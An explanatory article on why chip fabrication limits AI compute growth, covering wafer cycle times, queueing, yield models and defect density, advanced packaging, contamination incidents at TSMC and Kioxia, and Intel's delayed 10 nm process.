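# Why chip fabrication is a hard physical bottleneck: process know-how, yield and the time it takes to build capacity

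## How an advanced chip is made, and why its pace matters for AI forecasts

Semiconductor fabrication is the manufacture of electronic circuits on wafers, which in modern plants are silicon discs 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds transistors and their wiring on each wafer layer by layer, and the wafer is later cut into individual chips, or dies. AI developers train and run large models on these chips, so the output of a small number of fabs limits how much computing power they can buy.

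Most firms that design AI chips don't own a fab. Nvidia, for example, pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which in 2024 had over 60 percent of the world's contract chipmaking and 90 percent of advanced chipmaking, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026).

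The industry names each generation of manufacturing process, or node, after a length, such as 7 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. The number used to be the width of the chip's smallest feature, which was 130 nm in a 130 nm chip. Marketers kept shrinking the number after it stopped matching any distance on the chip. A 3 nm process still packs circuits more densely than a 5 nm one, but nobody can work out a chip's speed or cost from the label.

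### One wafer, some seventy layers

To make 3 nm AI chips, a machine first deposits a thin film, perhaps of metal or an insulator, on a wafer. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of a mask, which works as a stencil for that layer, onto the resist, and a developer washes part of the resist away. An etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Other machines strip off the leftover resist and clean the wafer, and a measuring tool checks film thickness, line width and alignment. The sequence then repeats for the next film.

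Each round is different. The early rounds form the transistors, and some of them involve firing ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties. The later rounds add the wiring. Each level of wiring needs at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the vertical connections to the level below.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 masks. About 20 of them use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind. *IC Manufacturing Drives CPU Performance*, a 1993 trade article, said that chips made with the standard technology of the time needed at most 18 masks. Counts of individual steps vary with what the counter includes. A 2017 description of advanced processes gave 600 to 1,000 or more, an industry figure from 2021 was up to 1,400, and Dylan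 Patel said "thousands".

A chip can have up to 100 layers, which must line up with each other to within nanometres, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines. If inspection finds a badly printed pattern before the etch, the fab can strip the resist and print again. After the etch, the layer usually can't be redone, so a wafer that fails at layer 60 wastes two months of work.

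### Why it takes months

Fab managers measure cycle time, the time from a wafer's entry into the fab to its exit, in days per mask layer. In Semiconductor Engineering's 2017 article *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, the Berkeley industrial engineer Robert Leachman put the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best fabs at 0.8. At the average rate, a wafer with 70 layers takes 10 to 15 weeks. An applications engineer at a chip company, writing on the site EmbeddedRelated, reviewed older benchmarks and thought 1 to 2 days more realistic, which gives 10 to 20 weeks. He disclaims any expertise in factory planning, but his range fits the figures he quotes from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, of 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 for advanced processes. The SIA adds up to six weeks for cutting, packaging and testing.

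EUV exposure takes up very little of that time. Patel estimates that an EUV machine processes roughly 75 wafers an hour, so each exposure takes about 48 seconds of machine time and all 20 take about 16 minutes. Deposition, etching and furnace work take longer, but both Semiconductor Engineering and the EmbeddedRelated author identify waiting as the largest part of cycle time.

Some of the waiting occurs because wafers travel in lots of 25. Overhead vehicles carry each lot from machine to machine in a sealed box, and a finished wafer cannot leave until the other 24 are done. In Leachman's example, a scanner needs one minute per wafer but holds the lot for 45 minutes.

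The rest is queueing. Because the machines are so expensive, a fab does not install a separate set for each layer. The same lot comes back to the same group of machines dozens of times and joins a line with lots at every other stage of completion. Queueing theory gives the simplest version of what happens next. For one machine with random arrivals and random processing times, where ρ is the share of time the machine is busy,

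average wait = processing time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

At 50 percent utilization, a lot waits as long as its processing takes. At 80 percent it waits four times as long, and at 95 percent nineteen times. Lots in real fabs wait far less than this, because fabs have several machines of each type and fairly regular processing times, but waiting still rises slowly at first and then very steeply as utilization increases. Chipmakers keep their cycle-time targets private, so it is hard to tell how much of the total time at a current node is waiting. A reader who commented under the Semiconductor Engineering article gave the usual target as two to three times the bare processing time, which would make half to two-thirds of the total waiting. This is thin evidence, though it is consistent with the other evidence.

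Chips would move through fabs faster if the fabs ran less full, but operators would rather have wafers wait than leave expensive machines idle. A typical fab costs about $10 billion and holds 1,200 production tools, each worth millions of dollars, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. The trade body SIA counted anything above 80 percent utilization as full in *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), and reported that fabs had been running above 95 percent since December 2020.

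So the three months are partly an economic choice, and a fab can finish an important wafer sooner by moving it to the front of every queue. Albert Charpentier, who led the design of the Commodore 64's chips, told the EmbeddedRelated author that the company's fab normally needed six to eight weeks, but turned one chip around in little more than a week for a trade show in January 1982. That process used only about seven masks, so the example doesn't suggest that a 3 nm wafer could be made in a week. Engineers improve a process by changing something, running wafers, measuring them and using the results to decide on the next change. If each cycle took twelve weeks, they could complete about four a year, one after another. Priority lots let them complete more, but delay everything else in the line.

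Processing some lots ahead of others does not increase a fab's output. Little's law relates cycle time to the number of lots in the fab and the rate at which it processes them. Semiconductor Engineering gives an example from the equipment maker KLA-Tencor, in which a fab that holds 12,000 lots and processes 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. Halving the number of lots would halve the cycle time if the machines still processed 4,000 a month, but it would not raise monthly output. To raise output, a fab needs more machines, faster machines, fewer steps per wafer, or a larger share of working dies.

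### The parts of an AI accelerator

A finished AI accelerator contains several pieces of silicon from different factories. According to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007, Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. TSMC makes the logic dies. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Logic and memory need such different manufacturing processes that no fab can put both on one piece of silicon, so TSMC mounts them side by side on a silicon base, called an interposer, which carries the dense wiring between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

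A shortage of any one of these parts holds up the whole product. In late 2025 TSMC's Arizona fab began making Blackwell wafers, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*, the dies still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging before they could be used as accelerators. Memory takes more wafers than logic. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity built from Rubin chips, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory.

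Rival chip designers also compete for the same production lines. Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Vera processor all use versions of TSMC's 3 nm process, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, so a company that switches from one designer to another may still have to wait for capacity on the same lines.

### Tacit knowledge

Running a fab takes know-how beyond the machines and the written instructions. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." A person can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for example, without being able to explain how. Here, tacit knowledge means know-how that people can use but have not written down, or cannot, and that others learn mainly through practice. Better record-keeping would capture the know-how that people could write down but haven't,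 but it might not help with the kind they can't put into words.

In an etching chamber, for example, the recipe (the written settings for one step on one machine) fixes gas flow, pressure, power and time. After a technician opens and cleans the chamber, its bare walls react with the plasma differently from walls that already carry a thin deposit, so the same recipe etches a little faster or slower for a while. The written procedure specifies how many dummy wafers to run to bring the chamber back to normal. A technician who has looked after that chamber for years may know that it needs more of them than its supposedly identical neighbour, or that a particular wobble in the pressure reading means a badly seated seal. She could write some of this down, but the rest is closer to pattern recognition and hard to put into words.

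Operators treat nominally equal machines differently. *Fab Trade-Offs*, by INFICON, which sells monitoring software to fabs, describes "soft dedication", the habit of favouring some tools in a group over others, and warns that it lengthens the queues at the favoured tools. It is less clear whether the habit reflects real knowledge of the machines, because INFICON also mentions inconvenient location as a cause.

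### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on what happens once AI systems do a large share of AI research. Better algorithms can go into use on existing hardware within days, but a better chip design first needs masks, a few months of wafer processing, and packaging. Making more chips per year than existing plants can produce requires more machines and eventually more fabs, which Patel says take two to three years to build, compared with less than one for a data centre. Forecasters therefore make an assumption about factories whether they let hardware keep pace with research or hold it fixed. The speed of factories limits the feedback loops in which AI improves chips or helps to make more of them.

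The case for treating fabrication as a hard bottleneck rests on three claims.

1. The knowledge is hard to write down or move.
2. Yield is sensitive to very many settings.
3. Capacity must be ordered years ahead.

The time ordinary transfers take is some evidence for the claim about knowledge. Moving an established product to another site usually adds six months, even when the plant already exists, and moving it to another manufacturer adds a year or more, according to the World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022). But much of the longer delay comes from redesigning the chip to suit the new manufacturer's process, which is a separate problem from tacit knowledge. And Patel, in an earlier interview on the same podcast, thought fab recipes were fairly easy to get by hiring people who know them, as the Chinese foundry SMIC did with engineers from TSMC. If he is right, the knowledge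 is not especially hard to move, even though it is hard to write down.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Each step works only within a certain range of settings, called its process window. These windows depend on one another. For example, the right etching time depends on how thick a film the previous machine laid down. Small losses also compound over many steps. If 99.9 percent of dies survived each of 1,000 steps, only 37 percent would survive them all. To limit these problems, fabs measure wafers constantly, and their software can adjust one step to make up for errors in the one before. The questions to test are how long a fab takes to bring a new process under this kind of control and how often it loses that control.

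SIA says a fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, while Intel says three to five years, probably because they are describing different kinds of plant and counting them as finished at different stages. The best reason to doubt that capacity is slow to build also comes from SIA. It projected that manufacturers would add over 20 percent to world wafer capacity between January 2020 and January 2022, and three-quarters of that addition was already running by October 2021. Given SIA's own building times, most of this capacity must have come from fabs already under way by the spring of 2020 or from new machines in existing buildings. Fabs already under way help only if someone ordered them before the demand appeared, but manufacturers can add machines after demand rises, as long as they have floor space and a supplier has machines to sell.

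## The yield of a large AI chip: how small defect rates add up

In a process with 1,000 steps, raising the survival rate at each step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent raises the share of working dies from 37 to about 90 percent. The per-step difference, less than a tenth of a percentage point, is too small to detect by counting dead dies after a single step, so fab engineers count defects per unit of area instead. This measure also lets them account for die size, which matters a great deal for AI chips.

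### Defect density and die size

Suppose N chip-killing defects land at random on a wafer of area W. The chance that one particular defect misses a die of area A is 1 − A/W. The die works only if all N defects miss it, which has probability (1 − A/W)^N. Defect density, D0, is N/W, so the same expression is (1 − A × D0/N)^N, and when N is large this comes very close to

Y = exp(−A × D0)

This is the Poisson yield model. A × D0 is the average number of killing defects per die, and Y is the probability that a die has none. D0 is the sum of the defect densities that each step contributes. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so at a D0 of 0.1 per square centimetre it carries about 71 killing defects. If 1,000 steps contribute equally, each can add only one for every 14 wafers.

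At that density, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of about 90 percent. An AI die of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, has a yield of 45 percent.

Real defects cluster, though. Flakes come off a chamber wall in a burst, or a scratch crosses several neighbouring dies. For a given average density, clustering raises yield, because a second defect on a die that has already failed does no further harm. Suppose half of a wafer has no defects and the other half has 0.2 per square centimetre. The average is still 0.1, but all of the large dies on the clean half work and 20 percent of those on the other half do, so the overall yield is 60 percent.

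Bernard Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this in 1964 by letting the density vary from place to place and averaging the Poisson formula over the variation. If the densities follow a triangular distribution that runs from zero to 2 × D0, the result is

Y = ((1 − exp(−A × D0)) / (A × D0))²

The negative binomial model, which Charles Stapper of IBM did much to develop, uses a gamma distribution instead:

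Y = (1 + A × D0/α)^(−α)

The clustering parameter α is small when defects cluster heavily, and the formula approaches Poisson's as α grows. The table uses α = 2.

| Die area | D0 (per sq cm) | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sq cm | 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 sq cm | 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 1 sq cm | 0.5 | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| 8 sq cm | 0.05 | 67% | 68% | 69% |
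| 8 sq cm | 0.1 | 45% | 47% | 51% |
| 8 sq cm | 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 11% |

The choice of yield model hardly matters for a phone chip, but it matters more for the AI die as D0 rises. At a D0 of 0.5, the negative binomial model predicts six times as many working AI dies as the Poisson model. Fabs fit α to their own data and rarely publish it, so an outsider's yield estimate for a large die on a new process could easily be several times too high or too low.

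The table also helps explain why phone chips usually go first on a new process. At a defect rate of 0.5, a phone chip is already a viable product, but a large AI die isn't. *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reported that the first chips on TSMC's 5 nm process were smartphone processors.

The cost of a working die rises faster than its area. A wafer has room for about 640 phone dies or 64 AI dies, after allowing for partial dies at the edge. The research institute Epoch AI uses a median price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer in *AI Chip Components*. At that price and a D0 of 0.1, the Poisson model gives a cost of about $35 for a working phone die and $690 for a working AI die, so eight times the area costs about twenty times as much. On the same model, halving D0 to 0.05 would yield 5 percent more working phone dies and 49 percent more working AI dies from the same wafers. For AI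 dies, that would add about as much output as building half a new fab, without any new machines. Spare circuits, described below, make the real gain much smaller.

### What TSMC has disclosed

TSMC does not appear to have published an absolute defect density for its 3 nm or 2 nm process. The last absolute figures it gave seem to be those in Cutress's article. The 7 nm process had 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began. The 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, and TSMC expected that to fall below 0.10 the next quarter. Nvidia's Blackwell dies use a later version of the 5 nm process, so 0.1 is a reasonable figure for them, though it may be too high after six years of production.

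TSMC has published only comparisons for its newer processes. Shilov (*TSMC*, May 2024) reported that N3E, the second version of the company's 3 nm process, had about the same defect density as 5 nm did at the same point in its life. N3E had been in volume production for about two quarters by then, so if the match held, its defect density was around 0.1 or slightly lower. TSMC also said the yield of N3P, the next version, was close to N3E's.

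In April 2025, two quarters before 2 nm production was due to start, TSMC showed a chart with a lower defect density for 2 nm than for 3 nm, 5 nm and 7 nm at the same stage. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* also describes the 2 nm curve as starting above the 5 nm curve and then falling much as the 3 nm curve had, so the lead over 5 nm must have been recent. A year later, with 2 nm in production, TSMC claimed that 2 nm yield was still improving faster than 3 nm yield had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). In a press release the same month, TSMC (2026) described the yield as strong but gave no number.

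Together, these comparisons suggest that 2 nm also gets to about 0.1 within a few quarters of the start of production. This estimate takes several steps of inference from TSMC's own marketing, and TSMC decides what counts as the start of mass production, the point from which the curves are compared. Still, the claims have been consistent across three generations, and customers who buy the wafers can check them.

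A yield percentage is much less informative without the die area. Public TV's *TSMC unveils advanced packaging breakthroughs and 2nm roadmap at symposium* put Samsung's 2 nm yield in the mid-50s percent. A 55 percent yield implies a defect density (D0) of 0.6 per square centimetre if the die is 1 square centimetre, which would be poor, but only 0.075 if the die is 8 square centimetres, which would be better than anything TSMC has disclosed.

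A similar problem affects TSMC's reported yield for A14, the process after 2 nm. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei reported a yield of close to 90 percent on a 256-megabit block of SRAM, the fast memory that chipmakers use as a test pattern. The block is tiny: if each memory cell takes up about 0.02 square micrometres, as on recent processes, the cells cover about 5 square millimetres in total. A 10 percent failure rate on that area implies about 2 defects per square centimetre, or perhaps 1 if the surrounding circuits double the area. Even at 1, fewer than one in a thousand 8 square centimetre dies would be free of defects. This overstates the problem for a real product, because memory cells are packed more tightly than most logic and fail more easily. TSMC also has time to reduce defects, since volume production isn't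 due until 2028. The figure shows that A14 is progressing, but it is little help in predicting when the process will be ready for AI dies.

### Spare circuits and partly working dies

In the formulas, a single killing defect makes a die unusable, but designers can make chips that still work with some defects. Most of an AI die consists of one small processor repeated many times. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 of them, and Nvidia sells the main version of the chip with 132 switched on. A defect in one of the 144 usually doesn't ruin the die, because the manufacturer disables that processor and uses the others. On-chip memory has spare rows and columns to replace defective ones.

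Suppose that circuits with spares make up 60 percent of an 8 square centimetre die. At a D0 of 0.1, the other 40 percent receives 0.32 killing defects on average, so the usable yield rises from 45 to 73 percent. If 80 percent of the die has spares, the yield is 85 percent. The chance that defects use up the spares is negligible at this density. These shares are illustrative, but the results fit Epoch AI's range for logic dies on advanced processes, which is typically 50 to 85 percent and lower for larger dies.

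This protection leaves 8 percent of the computing units unused on an H100 with 132 processors, even when all 144 on the die work, because customers want identical chips. Nvidia can sell dies with more faults as lesser models, such as the PCIe card version of the H100, which has 114 processors. The yield of an AI chip therefore depends partly on how many working processors its seller requires.

Spare circuits also weaken the argument that better yield could substitute for new capacity. If spares cover 80 percent of the die, halving D0 from 0.1 to 0.05 raises usable yield from 85 to 92 percent. That is 8 percent more usable chips, compared with the 49 percent calculated above without spares. Mature processes have therefore already achieved most of the possible gain in yield, but new processes with a high D0 can still improve a lot.

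### Stacks and packages

Losses compound again during assembly. An HBM stack may contain 12 memory dies. If each die has a 99 percent chance of surviving the stacking with good connections, the whole stack has a chance of 0.99^12, or about 89 percent. With 16 dies, the chance falls to 85 percent. For 95 percent of 12-die stacks to work, the success rate per die must be 99.6 percent. Memory makers reduce these losses by testing dies before stacking them and building in some spare connections, but a stack that fails beyond repair can still waste 11 good dies, which is a serious loss when HBM is scarce.

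The finished stacks go beside the logic dies on the interposer. A failure at this stage is more expensive than any before it, because the logic dies and HBM already attached are lost too. Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S, the older version of TSMC's packaging, at 95 to 99 percent. The yield of CoWoS-L, which TSMC introduced for Blackwell, started lower, but a mask change fixed the main problem by late 2024. Public TV reported that in 2026 a TSMC vice president put the yield of a still larger version above 98 percent. It also gave a yield of about 90 percent for EMIB-T, Intel's rival method.

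For a package with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, a 98 percent yield requires attaching each of the ten pieces successfully 99.8 percent of the time. The pieces must also work before they are attached. If TSMC mounted untested logic dies with a yield of 73 percent, only 53 percent of pairs would work, so manufacturers test dies first and discard the bad ones while they are still cheap.

In the running example, a wafer has 64 AI dies, 73 percent of them are usable, each package uses two dies, and 98 percent of packages work. That gives about 23 working packages per wafer, compared with 32 if nothing failed.

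### How a die fails

Engineers separate three kinds of yield loss. Random loss comes from particles and other accidents that could strike anywhere, and the Poisson formula and similar formulas describe it. Systematic loss comes from a mismatch between the design and the process. For example, one arrangement of wires may print badly every time, or the dies at the wafer's edge may all etch too slowly. Parametric loss occurs when every circuit on a die works, but the die runs too slowly or uses too much power to be sold.

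The difference between random and systematic loss matters most for a forecast. Engineers usually reduce random defects a little at a time, by cleaning and tuning many steps. A systematic fault can ruin nearly every die and then disappear when someone finds the cause, as with the CoWoS-L mask. Nobody can predict how long finding the cause will take, and such problems were largely why Intel's 10 nm process was years late.

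Systematic and parametric losses both come from steps that leave their process window. In lithography, the window has two main dimensions, light dose and focus. Too much light makes a line too narrow or too wide, depending on the resist, and poor focus blurs its edges. Engineers print the same pattern at many combinations of dose and focus, measure the lines, and mark the region where their width stays within, say, 10 percent of the target. The machine has to stay inside that region on every part of every wafer, even though wafers aren't perfectly flat.

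Line width affects a transistor's speed and leakage as well as whether it works. The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. If the gate is slightly too short, the transistor switches faster but leaks current when it is off, and if it is too long, the transistor is slow. A wafer whose gates are all 5 percent off may have no dead dies but many that fail the speed or power test.

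Overlay error, the misalignment between one layer and the layer below, combines with errors in line width. Suppose a design leaves a gap of 8 nm between a metal contact and a neighbouring wire that it must not touch. An overlay error of 3 nm reduces the gap to 5 nm. If the wire is also 4 nm too wide and the contact 2 nm too wide, their edges extend 2 nm and 1 nm further into the gap, leaving only 2 nm. Current may leak across that gap or break through it after a few months of use. Each of the three errors might be within its own limit. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists reducing overlay errors and making mask patterns more uniform as part of its lithography research, alongside reducing defects in materials.

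EUV lithography reduced some of these losses. Before EUV, fabs had to print the finest layers in several passes, each with its own alignment and chance of a defect. Cutress noted that one EUV step could replace four older ones, which may partly explain why 5 nm had fewer defects than 7 nm at the same stage of development. Repeated EUV exposures add the same risks. The first version of TSMC's 3 nm process used two EUV exposures for some layers, but a later version, N3E, does not. According to Shilov, this change widens the process window in some cases but somewhat reduces transistor density.

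But EUV also causes random failures unrelated to dirt. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from the previous generation of machines, so the same dose contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. At a typical dose, about 80 photons fall on a patch of resist 2 nm on a side. The resist absorbs perhaps a fifth of them, or 16, and chance moves that number up or down by about 4. The molecules that react to the light are also unevenly spread. Very rarely, these variations combine so that a hole doesn't open or two lines merge, even with the machine at its ideal settings.

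A large chip needs an extremely low failure rate per contact. A die with 300 billion small contacts, about three for each transistor on one of Blackwell's logic dies, has an average of 0.3 failures if one contact in a trillion fails. Without spares, 74 percent of such dies work. If one contact in 100 billion fails, only 5 percent work. A higher exposure dose raises yield by making these failures rarer, but each exposure then takes longer, so the EUV machines, the most expensive in the fab, process fewer wafers an hour.

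Many faults stay hidden for a long time. For example, if a deposition machine lays down a film slightly thicker than the etch recipe allows for, the etch may stop just short of the bottom of a contact hole and leave a nanometre or two of insulator. From above, the hole looks normal. The next machine fills it with metal, and later machines take hundreds of steps to build more than a dozen levels of wiring on top. The fault shows up when a tester sends current through the finished circuit, perhaps two months after the etch.

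Fabs shorten this delay by putting small test structures in the gaps between dies and probing them partway through production. The results can point to a cause. If transistors switch at the wrong voltage, for example, engineers look first at the few machines that form the gate. Some fabs also fine-tune a critical step by running two or three wafers of a lot through it first, measuring them, and correcting the settings for the rest. These checks take time and machine capacity, and they find only faults that someone thought to look for.

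### Two contaminations, and how fabs try to prevent them

In January 2019 TSMC noticed low yields at Fab 14B in Tainan, which made 12 nm and 16 nm chips. The cause was a batch of photoresist. TSMC explained in February that the supplier had treated one component abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the resist. TSMC scrapped the damaged wafers and estimated that the incident would reduce its first-quarter revenue by $550 million, about 7 percent of what it had expected, and its gross margin by 2.6 percentage points. It brought other orders forward to offset part of the lost revenue and expected to make up most of the lost sales in the second quarter.

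Early press reports mentioned about 10,000 wafers, and TSMC later acknowledged that the damage was greater than it first thought. If a wafer of that generation sold for $4,000 to $6,000, the $550 million revenue figure corresponds to roughly 90,000 to 140,000 wafers.

TSMC announced the problem on 28 January but does not appear to have said when it first used the bad batch, so the time to detection is uncertain. The size of the loss is not enough to work it out. When a single machine goes wrong, the number of damaged wafers is roughly the number it processes per day multiplied by the days until someone notices. But a resist used on many layers reaches wafers at every stage of completion at the same time. In a fab where a wafer gets a new layer every day or so, two weeks with a bad resist could damage a large share of the wafers in the building.

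TSMC monitored its process extensively but still found this fault through its yields. The basic monitoring method is statistical process control (SPC). Engineers plot a measurement, such as film thickness, for successive wafers and draw limits three standard deviations above and below its usual average. A reading outside the limits triggers an alarm, and the fab stops the machine until someone checks it.

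Wider limits reduce false alarms but hide real changes. With the usual limits, about one reading in 370 from a healthy process falls outside by chance, if the readings follow a bell curve. A fab with 1,000 machines and 250 sensor signals from each would get almost 700 false alarms every time it checked all the signals once. If the process average shifts by one standard deviation, an alarm takes 44 readings on average. A fab that measures one wafer in each lot of 25 would process about 1,100 wafers in that time. Extra rules, such as an alarm after eight readings in a row on the same side of the average, catch small shifts sooner but cause more false alarms.

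SPC also works only on quantities that someone measures. A resist may have the right thickness and viscosity and still contain a polymer that nobody tests for. One remedy is to check materials earlier in the supply chain. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, the company monitors raw materials in a chemical laboratory and sends experts to suppliers' plants to train managers and production staff in SPC and help set up real-time monitoring of critical processes. The report doesn't connect this work with the 2019 incident, but such controls might have caught the bad batch before it reached the fab.

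Another defence is machine matching, in which fabs adjust machines of the same type until they give nearly identical results, so that a batch of wafers can go to whichever machine is free. Suppose a film's thickness may vary by up to 3 percent from its target, and each machine's output has a standard deviation of 1 percent. A machine centred on the target puts 0.3 percent of wafers outside the limits. If one machine runs 1 percent thick and its neighbour 1 percent thin, each puts about 2.3 percent outside, more than eight times as many, although neither machine's standard deviation has changed.

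Well-matched machines also make faults easier to trace. If wafers that went through one etching chamber have lower yields than wafers that went through the other nine, engineers know to inspect that chamber. They could not make such a comparison for the bad photoresist wherever all the machines used the same batch.

The second contamination spread even further. In February 2022 Western Digital and Kioxia, which jointly run flash-memory fabs in Japan, announced that contaminated materials had affected production at two sites, Yokkaichi and Kitakami, about 600 km apart. Kioxia said the disruption began in late January. Western Digital first estimated it would lose at least 6.5 exabytes of flash memory, which the market research firm TrendForce put at about 13 percent of the two companies' output for the quarter and 3 percent for the year. Western Digital later recorded charges of a little over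 $200 million. The companies didn't publicly identify the material, and they don't appear to have said how long they had used it before noticing the contamination.

Having two sites gave no protection because both relied on the same supply. The damage in both incidents was mostly temporary. TSMC lost about 7 percent of one quarter's expected revenue, but under 2 percent of its revenue for the year. A similar event could delay a particular AI chip by a few months if it hit the line making that chip. It would barely affect how much computing power the industry adds over several years, unless such events became far more common.

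When a fab stops a line to find and remove contamination, some of the wafers waiting between steps spoil. Bare silicon grows a thin layer of oxide in air, so a freshly cleaned wafer may have to enter the next furnace within a few hours. Exposed copper corrodes. Engineers therefore set a maximum waiting time between certain steps, and a lot that exceeds it has to be cleaned again, if the process allows, or scrapped.

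These limits matter in normal operation too. Queues grow steeply as machines approach full use, so a fab running at 95 percent of capacity would often exceed a four-hour limit if it released lots as soon as they were ready. Its scheduling software has to hold each lot before the cleaning step until the furnace has room. The fab can keep some furnace capacity idle, which reduces output, or run the furnace full and accept that a breakdown will spoil some of the wafers already cleaned.

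## Intel's 10 nm process: a delay of years caused by yield

For years Intel claimed that its manufacturing was about three years ahead of its competitors', according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. It lost that lead on the 10 nm process because it spent years unable to get enough working dies from each wafer, even though it had the buildings, the machines and plenty of cash.

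### The postponements

Press accounts differ on when 10 nm was originally due. Tom's Hardware wrote that Intel had promised it for 2015, and IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* cites an early estimate of the start of that year. AnandTech put planned volume production in late 2016. The earlier dates may refer to first chips rather than volume production, so it is safer to measure the delay from late 2016.

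In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, postponed the first 10 nm chips, code-named Cannon Lake, to the second half of 2017. CRN's *Moore's Law Delay* reported him as saying that lithography was getting harder with each generation. According to Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Finally Comes Clean on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Issues*, he gave few other details, except that the problems were "similar" to those at 14 nm. In the meantime, Intel released another family of 14 nm processors.

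By early 2018 Intel was shipping a few 10 nm chips and planned volume production for the second half of the year. In April it postponed volume production to 2019 (Intel, 2018). Krzanich told analysts that yields were improving more slowly than expected. He said Intel understood the causes and had worked out fixes, which would "take time to implement and qualify".

Intel officially launched Cannon Lake in May 2018 as a single dual-core laptop processor with its graphics circuits switched off. The chip let Intel say it was shipping 10 nm products, but Intel had not answered when Tom's Hardware asked who was buying them. Intel discontinued the chip in early 2020.

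In its results for the first quarter of 2019, Intel (2019) said it was "ramping 10nm". Its first high-volume 10 nm processor, the Ice Lake laptop chip, began shipping that summer, about two and a half years after the late 2016 date. The server version, which has much larger dies, came out in April 2021, and Intel did not make more 10 nm wafers than 14 nm ones until around the middle of that year.

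### Printing lines finer than the light allows

Krzanich put most of the blame on multiple patterning, which means building up one layer's pattern in several passes. Chipmakers needed it because the lithography machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The finest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) that such a machine can print in a single exposure is

smallest pitch = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture

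The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For the best 193 nm machines it is 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nm. In production the limit is closer to 80 nm.

To get finer lines, a fab can use self-aligned double patterning. The fab prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm, coats them with a thin film and etches the film away from the flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the sides of each line. It then removes the temporary lines. Each one leaves two thin walls of film behind, so there are twice as many lines, at a pitch of 40 nm. In quadruple patterning, the fab repeats the process with the walls as the new temporary lines.

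The tightest wiring in Intel's 10 nm process had a pitch of 36 nm. Double patterning would have required printing lines at a 72 nm pitch, almost exactly at the theoretical limit, so Intel used quadruple patterning, starting from 144 nm.

The extra round leaves less room for error. Suppose the printed lines should be 54 nm wide and both films 18 nm thick. All the resulting walls and gaps are then 18 nm wide, and the gaps become trenches for the wires. If the printed lines are 2 nm too wide and each film is 1 nm too thick, three of every four gaps are 18 or 19 nm wide, but the fourth is only 12 nm. With double patterning to a 40 nm pitch, the same errors would narrow every second gap from 20 to 16 nm.

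Both methods produce long parallel lines, which the fab must cut into separate wires using further masks. In Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich said that some features took "four, five, six layers of patterning".

More passes also slow the search for faults. If ten layers each need five masks instead of two, each wafer needs 30 extra masks. At the usual 1 to 1.5 days per mask, engineers wait another 30 to 45 days for the result of each full experiment.

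### The density target and what it required

Intel wanted 10 nm to pack 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area as 14 nm did. Krzanich told analysts that Intel thought it had bitten off "a little too much in this case". He said the target for 14 nm had been 2.4, and that other chipmakers typically aimed for 1.5 to 2.0.

Finer lines provided only part of the 2.7-fold increase in density. Between Intel's 14 nm and 10 nm processes, the pitch of the transistor gates fell from 70 to 54 nm and that of the tightest wires from 52 to 36 nm. Together these reductions increase density by a factor of about 1.9, which is within the range Krzanich gave for other companies. The remaining factor of about 1.4 had to come from more compact circuit layouts, one of which required a new way of connecting the gates.

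A transistor's gate normally extends slightly past the transistor, and the metal contact that connects the gate to the wiring lands on that extension. This keeps it well away from the contacts to the transistor's other two terminals, which sit on either side of the gate. Intel moved the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which it said saved about 10 percent of the area. The centres of the gates are 54 nm apart, so the centre of the gate contact is then only 27 nm from the centres of the neighbouring contacts. To prevent short circuits, Intel covered the gates with one insulator and the neighbouring contacts with another, and used etches that each remove one insulator and leave the other. The method fails if an insulating layer is too thin or an etch removes the wrong material.

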